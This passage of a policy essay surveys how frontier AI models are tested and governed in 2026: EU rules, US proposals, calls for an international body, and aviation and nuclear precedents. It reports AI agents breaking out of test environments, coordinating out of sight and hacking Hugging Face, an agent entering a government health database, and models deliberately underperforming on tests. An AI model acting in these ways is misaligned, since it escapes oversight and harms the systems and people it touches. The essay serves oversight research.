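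The Code is more demanding about elicitation. A company must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as people who might misuse them would, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Its testers need enough time and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Twenty business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case its testers missed something.

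Qualified outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when a company has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The company can go ahead without outside testing, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Everything depends on that margin. Suppose there are five independent benchmarks and the two models are equally capable. With no margin, the new model passes only if it happens to score lower all five times, and the chance of that is

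(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%.

If the margin is two standard errors of the difference, the chance rises to 0.977⁵, or about 89%. But a model that is really one standard error better on every benchmark would then also pass about 42% of the time. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement error with a wide safety margin, which would make the test harder to pass, and it gives no figure for either margin. A shared statistical method would be useful.

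The company reports its results to the EU's AI Office before release, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may be too few to reveal faults in a test. In the Network's 2025 cybersecurity test, a search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one agent's failed attempts. An official who read five random failures from such a test would have about a 50% chance of seeing no faults (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should routinely.

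The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to request information, access to models and recalls, among other things, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Tracing the Code's requirements to earlier work

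The Code came out on 10 July 2025, a week before the Network published its agent test. NIST's draft and the Network's guideline followed in 2026, so of the Network's main testing work, only the 2024 pilot, the 2024 statement on risk assessment and the language test of early 2025 could have influenced the drafters.

The Code's clearest link to earlier testing work is that it names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which changed its name five months later. When signatories draw up their lists of risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, a panel of independent experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose. The Code cites the Network as an example of such an initiative. This gives the Network a possible role in deciding which risks companies look for, but none in how they test.

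The three requirements for a valid test are harder to trace. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) grouped evaluation practices under the same three headings two months before the Code appeared. It drew on statistics, psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning, and the terms are much older than AI testing. The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957. "Reproducible" was also one of the Network's six criteria for a good risk assessment in 2024, in a statement that the AI Office coordinated. The AI Office also oversaw work on the Code, so some influence is plausible, but everyone may equally have been using ordinary scientific vocabulary.

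The law goes further than the guidelines on elicitation. The drafters had good evidence available from the pilot, which had shown that better prompting could raise a reading score by more than 9 points, though nothing shows that they used it. Their rule about matching the efforts of likely misusers is stricter than the Network's later guideline, which sets no minimum effort. The Code also lists red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable methods, and it covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The Network left red-teaming, uplift studies and propensities out of its guideline. European developers' lawyers therefore have to decide what "state of the art" means for tests that the institutes have not yet agreed on.

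The phrase "state of the art" is also the easiest way for later guidelines to gain legal force, because nobody would have to amend the Act or the Code first. An official checking whether a company's 2027 evaluation was state of the art could ask whether the company kept its tuning questions separate from its final test, as the Network advises. This remains only a possibility until the Commission relies on a guideline in this way.

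### Presumption of conformity and the late standards

A harmonised standard would give companies more certainty than the Code does. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for part of the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to the finished standard, a company that conforms to the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

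The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. Araujo and colleagues overstated the effect of codes of practice in 2024 when they wrote as though the codes would bring the same benefit. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable practical tool, but the Code includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

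The European Parliament gives this timetable for the standards and the rules that depend on them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission updates the request after CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| Mid-2026 | EU amends the Act and postpones the high-risk rules, partly because the standards are late |
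| October 2026 | First harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The first standard came 41 months after the request, and it covers how a company manages quality. The others were still in development in October. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, the kind that the institutes test.

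These delays are probably the best evidence that technical work should start before a law does. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 amendments to the Act more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU merely gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that a better supply of standards would only partly solve. An early start also doesn't guarantee that standards will be ready on time. ISO and IEC had been writing AI standards since 2017, and Europe still lacked most of the standards it needed.

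In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even at that speed, if the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027, it would arrive in about 2031. A proposal to allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions, is more useful for AI testing. If that covered documents like the Network's guideline, the EU could use them without waiting for CEN and CENELEC to write their own. The Commission also wants to clarify when it can fall back on "common specifications" because a standard isn't ready.

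Faster routes could make it harder for outsiders to see who is writing the rules. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that this is already a concern. A presumption of conformity gives the people who draft a standard considerable public power, so it seems reasonable to ask for more openness from them than from people who write voluntary guidelines.

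### California, South Korea and Japan

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mostly a transparency law. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to use a particular test or let an institute run one.

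This requirement came from existing industry practice. Leading companies had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and sixteen of them promised to do so at the 2024 Seoul summit. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers already did this voluntarily, but that some reported too little. California therefore made the practice compulsory, much as advocates of soft law had hoped. But the practice consisted of companies describing their own testing, and the law made no visible use of the institutes' scoring rules or statistical methods.

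SB 53's reference to international standards resembles the EU's "state of the art" but is weaker. Companies must explain how they incorporate standards, so if ISO finishes its document on testing generative AI, Californian developers will probably have to address it. They could say little about it without breaking a rule about the test itself.

South Korea's AI Basic Act wrote the AI safety institute into law. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, a month after the country's own institute opened, and it took effect in January 2026. It provides for the science ministry to run such an institute, with tasks that include research on evaluation methods, work on standards and international exchange. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. An institute that takes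 part in the Network's joint tests is therefore well placed to advise the officials who read those reports. This is a promising way for shared methods to reach regulators, although a mandate to research the methods does not oblige anyone to use them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no penalties. It directs the government to prepare guidelines consistent with international norms and to help develop those norms. Japan could follow a Network guideline under this provision without new legislation, but the wording is too general to trace to any particular test or method.

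### Federal proposals in the United States

In June 2026, the US government stopped AI models without a testing law. It used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials improvised again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can act quickly this way, but developers can't prepare for it as they could for a published test.

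By the autumn, several more orderly arrangements were on offer. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. Two chief executives published essays, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

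| Proposal | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No | Federal agencies, with classified cyber benchmarks | Nobody, under this order |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for very large developers | Private verifiers with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Amodei's essay | Yes, above a computing threshold | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | The government, for four named risks |
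| Hassabis's essay | At first no, later yes | A new standards body, working with federal agencies | A model that failed could not enter the US market |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Private evaluators who register but need no licence | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The executive order made little use of CAISI, the American testing centre. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on a benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Executive Office of the President explicitly said that the section on model testing does not authorise compulsory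 licensing or preclearance.

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, from June, gave the centre a much larger role. The draft would have written CAISI into law and had it certify the private verifiers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, adds that a verifier could lose its licence for using obsolete methods. This addresses the worry that a law will freeze immature tests, because verifiers would have to keep up with the field. CAISI's guidelines would be an obvious measure of whether they had.

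Other parts of that draft came from the states. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the draft's independent audits to SB 315, a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed. The draft's deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days normally and 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, are the same as California's. Stanciuc notes that the thresholds in Anthropic's draft, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, also mirror Californian law. Copying numbers and deadlines from one statute to another is much easier than writing down a method for finding out whether a model could cause $1 billion in damage.

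The FRONTIER Act kept the licensing of verifiers. It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that emergency orders could cover models a company uses only internally. A test required only before release would not catch a dangerous model that the company never releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

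Anthropic's leaked draft would leave less room for testing methods to develop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, which is the lenient-tester problem among companies rather than countries.

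To block a model, the department would have to convince a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim grants that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

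The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic had argued for in public. Amodei wanted private evaluators to work under government authorisation and inspection. The summary of Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for standards for evaluators and opposes overriding state law unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework. A court hearing may well protect a company from arbitrary orders, a fair concern after June 2026, but that is no reason to let evaluators work without a licence.

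### Certification before release, or a voluntary start

Amodei compares AI models with aircraft. Every model above a computing threshold would have to pass an outside assessment for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but would apply it only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

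Amodei doesn't think governments should have done this earlier. In 2023 and 2024, the essay argues, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, such as SB 53, to gather evidence for stricter ones. This is close to the general case for soft law, except that transparency was already compulsory in California by the time Amodei asked for stricter laws. Amodei also acknowledges the main drawback of waiting, and worries that governments are now at least a year behind the technology.

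Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes starting with a voluntary scheme. A new American standards body, modelled on the organisation that polices US stockbrokers, would write the tests and update them perhaps every quarter. The industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. Leading developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it to enter the US market.

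The proposal turns the hope behind the institutes into an explicit plan, but it doesn't specify what would count as proof. That will be difficult to settle, because safe models that pass reveal nothing about how often the test would miss a dangerous one. Suppose that five dangerous models come along and the test catches all of them. The true miss rate *m* could still be as high as the value that solves

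(1 − m)⁵ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 45%,

at 95% confidence. Waiting for more dangerous models is an unattractive way to narrow this down. A better way would be to train models with known hidden abilities or bad habits, keep them isolated and see whether testers find the flaw. Catching all of 60 such models would bring the upper limit down to about 5%, at least for flaws of the kind that people know how to plant. If Congress wants a voluntary scheme to become compulsory, it should probably define a trial like this in advance. Otherwise a company that dislikes the results can always argue that the test isn't ready.

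Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, question the funding as well. They compare it with that of credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took money from the firms whose products they rated. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe". They think measurement is too immature to certify a particular model on a particular day, so they would certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead. That would avoid false precision, but it has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so evidence about the model itself seems necessary too.

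### Access as a favour and access as a duty

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, although it has no legal power to make companies hand them over. Other institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use its Inspect software. The US has had a similar experience with CAISI's voluntary agreements. Companies evidently benefit from these arrangements, perhaps through free expert testing and some goodwill from governments that could regulate them.

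This is good evidence that voluntary access can work, but it comes from companies that agreed to cooperate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies grant access at their discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute regained access after 17 days. These tests have little time to spare. A 30-day window before release contains 20 to 22 business days, barely enough for the 20 that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. If a model had been due out 30 days after the White House's request, the British testers would have had only 13 days, or about nine business days.

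A British statute would have helped only in part. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, and a developer that obeyed the White House would have to delay its British release. It might well accept the delay, since its own government can harm it more than losing British customers for a few weeks would. European law has the same limit. The Commission can demand access and order recalls, and the EU market is large enough to make those threats matter, but a company can still hold a model back from Europe.

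Legal compulsion also does not necessarily bring testers in earlier. Signatories of the Code must report to the AI Office before release and let outside evaluators test the model, but the AI Office is not guaranteed time to run its own tests. When the British institute gets access, it can find a flaw while the developer still has time to fix it, whereas an official who learns of the same flaw from a report just before release has fewer options.

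Law most clearly adds protection for testers and consequences for companies. Under the Code, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. They must not release a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can negotiate for the same terms, but it has to do so with each company and risks losing access if it publishes something embarrassing.

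Compulsory access could make companies less cooperative. Engineers shared code and logs freely in the 2024 pilot, but a company that fears a fine may involve its lawyers and share only what the law requires. The sensible arrangement is probably to give officials a legal power to require access that they rarely use, and to keep day-to-day testing by agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that the British institute depend less on early access. It could help set requirements for private evaluators of critical systems, and the UK's national accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. Government buyers would then create demand for good testing even if a developer or the White House blocked early access again.

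## September to December 2026: calls for an international body with a mandate

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the attack in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health statistics database. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that this breach happened in June, about three months before the government heard of it. Such delays probably explain why governments and companies so often asked for incident reporting that autumn.

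### The Call for Control

On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified outside evaluators. They want governments to coordinate on common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

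The signatories took on no duties by signing. The leaders call testing mandatory and address the demand to companies, but don't say who would compel them. They don't define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one. They also don't mention publishing test results, so a company could arguably satisfy the text while disclosing its testing procedure but not its scores. Still, the Call goes well beyond the Seoul statement of 2024, in which governments pledged to make their technical methods compatible but didn't plan for any verification.

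*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also urged companies to "pace the frontier", or slow development until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but didn't help work out the details. In *Statement*, for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed that week's calls at the UN but wanted practical solutions.

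### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting that France convened on 23 September 2026 was a briefing, so it created no commitments, but it was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

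The four invited speakers largely agreed that information about AI incidents should be shared (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and Amodei wanted states to notify one another of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did.

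Altman and Amodei also asked for common testing standards. Amodei wanted the standards to cover misuse and loss of control, and proposed a system that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

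Governments disagreed more. According to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. The US and Russia can both veto Security Council resolutions, so a testing body is unlikely to get its mandate from the Council soon.

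### Britain and Canada renew their partnership

The UK did not sign the Call, but on 13 October it renewed a 2024 partnership with Canada, a signatory. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out work on standards, information sharing and technical cooperation between the two countries' institutes.

The firmest promises are to share information. The institutes will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and the governments will pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, a possible first step towards accepting each other's assessments. They are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations, and they do not promise to publish results or report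 incidents to anyone else.

That is modest for two institutes that had already worked together on the Network's tests. But two close allies can share confidential material that a group of ten might not, and the Five Eyes arrangement gives them a channel for sharing it.

### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced a longer text, this time signed by companies as well as governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Two press reports, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) and Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), both counted six countries and ten companies. Stanciuc's list leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

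The wording gets firmer and softer from one subject to the next:

- **Common standards.** Governments, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards and tools. They set no date.
- **Testing.** Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".
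- **Publication.** Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository.
- **Incident reports.** Signatories commit to information sharing in general, but on a new mechanism they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
- **Shutdown.** Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use.

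A company that lets no outsiders test its models could say that this is its existing practice. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country whose authorities haven't set any. The section on incidents is weaker than what Altman and Amodei had requested from the Security Council seven weeks earlier, although both their companies signed it.

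CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The promise to publish could still be useful, because outsiders can check whether a repository exists and whether its results share a format. Most declarations of this kind are harder to check.

Only five countries appear on both the launch list of the Call and the Dutch list for Paris:

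| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Only the Paris Declaration | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, UK |
| Neither | US, China and India, among others |

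The Call raises the idea of a new institution, but the Paris text doesn't. Japan and the UK may have wanted common tests without one, but France probably didn't, because its foreign minister had asked the Security Council for a global governance mechanism. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the US did not sign.

The Call was for governments, so no companies signed it. Google and Meta are the most prominent companies missing from the Paris list, which also lacks xAI and every Chinese developer. Google DeepMind and xAI have both agreed to let CAISI test their models, so their absence doesn't mean they refuse outside testing. Both texts are still open to new signatories.

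### What the Paris text gives the Network

The signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They do not give the Network a task, funding or a deadline.

The signatories couldn't easily have done more, because they include only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) and so can't instruct it. The UK coordinates the Network and could put the Paris commitments on its agenda, but the US would have to accept work based on a declaration it didn't sign.

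The Network could help most with the repository. At San Diego, its members did not settle how flexible a template for test reports should be, and the Paris signatories need an answer before they can publish in a standard format. The signatories also need a rule for deciding which findings are sensitive, because without one a developer could classify any embarrassing result as sensitive. The Canadian institute's advice on what to withhold would be a reasonable start.

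### What a standing body would do

The Call proposes an institution with three functions. It would set standards by choosing the test methods its members use, and enable verification by checking whether states or companies had done what they promised. It would also convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, a function that depends heavily on how the body treats uncertain measurements.

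Suppose five institutes test a model against a threshold score, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, and the model's true score is 2.5 points below the threshold. Each institute has about a 16% chance of reporting a score above it. If a single report is enough to summon governments, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%.

If at least three institutes must report a crossing, the chance falls to about 3%. A model that is actually 2.5 points above the threshold would still trigger a meeting 97% of the time. These figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent. If all five use the same weak prompt, they could all miss the same dangerous ability. Such a body should therefore have its testers share a scoring method but try to elicit capabilities in different ways.

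António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has cited aviation and nuclear energy as precedents, though the systems in those two fields check very different things. He made the comparison in September 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports a similar remark on 24 November 2026.

### Aviation: auditing the state

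The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, does not certify aircraft. Its system works in five steps:

1. ICAO's council adopts a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, typically about two years after the first proposal.
2. Each member state writes the standard into its own rules or notifies ICAO of any differences.
3. The state's aviation authority certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and supervises airlines. Other members must recognise its certificates if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum.
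4. ICAO's auditors examine the authority, including its laws, its inspectors and its capacity to investigate accidents.
5. If they find a serious gap that the state doesn't fix, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so it relies on its member states to act. In 2015 it published a concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the US downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in 2017.

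The audits would transfer well to AI. Without access to unreleased models, an international body could still check whether the British or Korean institute has competent staff, sound methods and enough independence from developers. Accreditation bodies already evaluate one another in a similar way. A good audit of a foreign institute would give a government some reason to rely on that institute's reports, though the joint tests suggest the government should be more cautious about relying on exact scores.

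Delangue's proposal on agent traces also resembles the use of flight recorders in aviation. Investigators publish what they learn from a crash so that every airline can avoid a similar one. But a crash is hard to conceal, whereas the Australian government took months to learn about its breach.

AI differs from aviation in other ways too. Nearly every country has airlines to supervise and airports that foreign carriers want to use, so states have something to lose and can put pressure on each other. AI development is far more concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most states would have no leading developer to supervise. They could still block a foreign company's service, much as they can refuse an airline permission to land, but they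 would struggle to recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

### Nuclear safeguards: inspecting the site

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes to the material itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and its operators keep accounts of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors then weigh items, take samples and check seals and cameras. They compare what they find with the accounts:

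material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, they have 1 kg to explain. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which gives it a physical basis for judging how serious a gap is. If the IAEA finds that a state has broken its agreement, its board can report that state to the Security Council.

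The accounts are useful only if a state's declaration is complete. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

The accounting method fails for AI models because copying a model leaves the original in place, so the stock balances even after a theft. There is also no equivalent of 8 kg, since nobody has established what benchmark score corresponds to one biological weapon.

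Inspectors could count computer chips, though. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A building with 10,000 such chips uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. But a company could split the work between sites, and better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Inspectors would also still need test methods, because counting chips doesn't show how a finished model behaves.

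The biggest difference is political. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the US and China, and doesn't require them to accept the full safeguards that apply to other members. An AI agreement on the same terms would exempt the two countries with about 90% of that supercomputing power from full safeguards.

The aviation model is therefore the better starting point for testing. It would be enough to help Kenya decide whether to trust a British test report. If the US and China ever agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, which would require something closer to nuclear inspection.

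### Four objections

Developers won't want to give foreign officials access to their unreleased models, and governments won't want to share test questions about biological weapons. The IAEA has handled confidential designs for decades, so international inspectors can evidently keep some secrets. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would exclude access to American models even from talks limited to technical risks. An audit of institutes avoids most of this problem because the models and the dangerous questions stay in their own countries. But other countries have to trust the auditors' judgment about tests they can't see.

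**Speed.** The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote after the Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams. ICAO takes two years to adopt a standard. If an AI body took that long to adopt a test, companies would already have replaced the models it was meant for. The founding states could avoid this delay by fixing only the duties in a treaty and letting technical staff update the tests. The Network went from its San Diego consensus to a finished guideline in about seven months.

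Creating the body is likely to take years. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957. On the same schedule, a body that leaders first called for in September 2026 would open in 2030. Voluntary cooperation would have to cover the years in between.

The US rejects global governance of AI and China is building its own organisation, but the two countries do talk. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that after a September summit they agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

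MacCarthy and Schonander want those talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if a country has no agency that can evaluate models and define thresholds, its leaders can agree on a channel, but there will be nobody to follow through. This warning would apply to any new international body as well.

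The IAEA is an encouraging but limited precedent for cooperation between rivals on AI. The US and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from the start, despite the Cold War, but they were mostly agreeing to inspections of other countries. An AI body would have to inspect mainly the rivals themselves.

The Network already compares test methods, so a second organisation would duplicate some of its work and compete with it for a small number of experts. A new body could reasonably reply that the Network has only ten members, compared with the UN's 193, and cannot oblige anyone to do anything. The sensible division would be for the Network to develop methods and the new body to handle membership, audits and meetings. The risk for the Network is that the US, which stayed in a group devoted to measurement, might leave if that group became the technical arm of an institution it opposes.

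### The UN processes and the G20

The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies in August 2025, but neither tests models. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and a three-year remit. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel could still help a future body by establishing which incidents happened and what they showed, as it did with the attack on Hugging Face.

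The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has only one session left. At the first session, Guterres argued that when countries align their testing, "safety travels with the technology" (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). In the Security Council on 24 November, he went further and asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. But he is about to step down, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of his successor as critical for the UN's work on AI.

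Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that AI would be central to the presidency, and said the same week that the UK wanted to broker a global agreement. The UK and Norway, a leading signatory of the Call, have since issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

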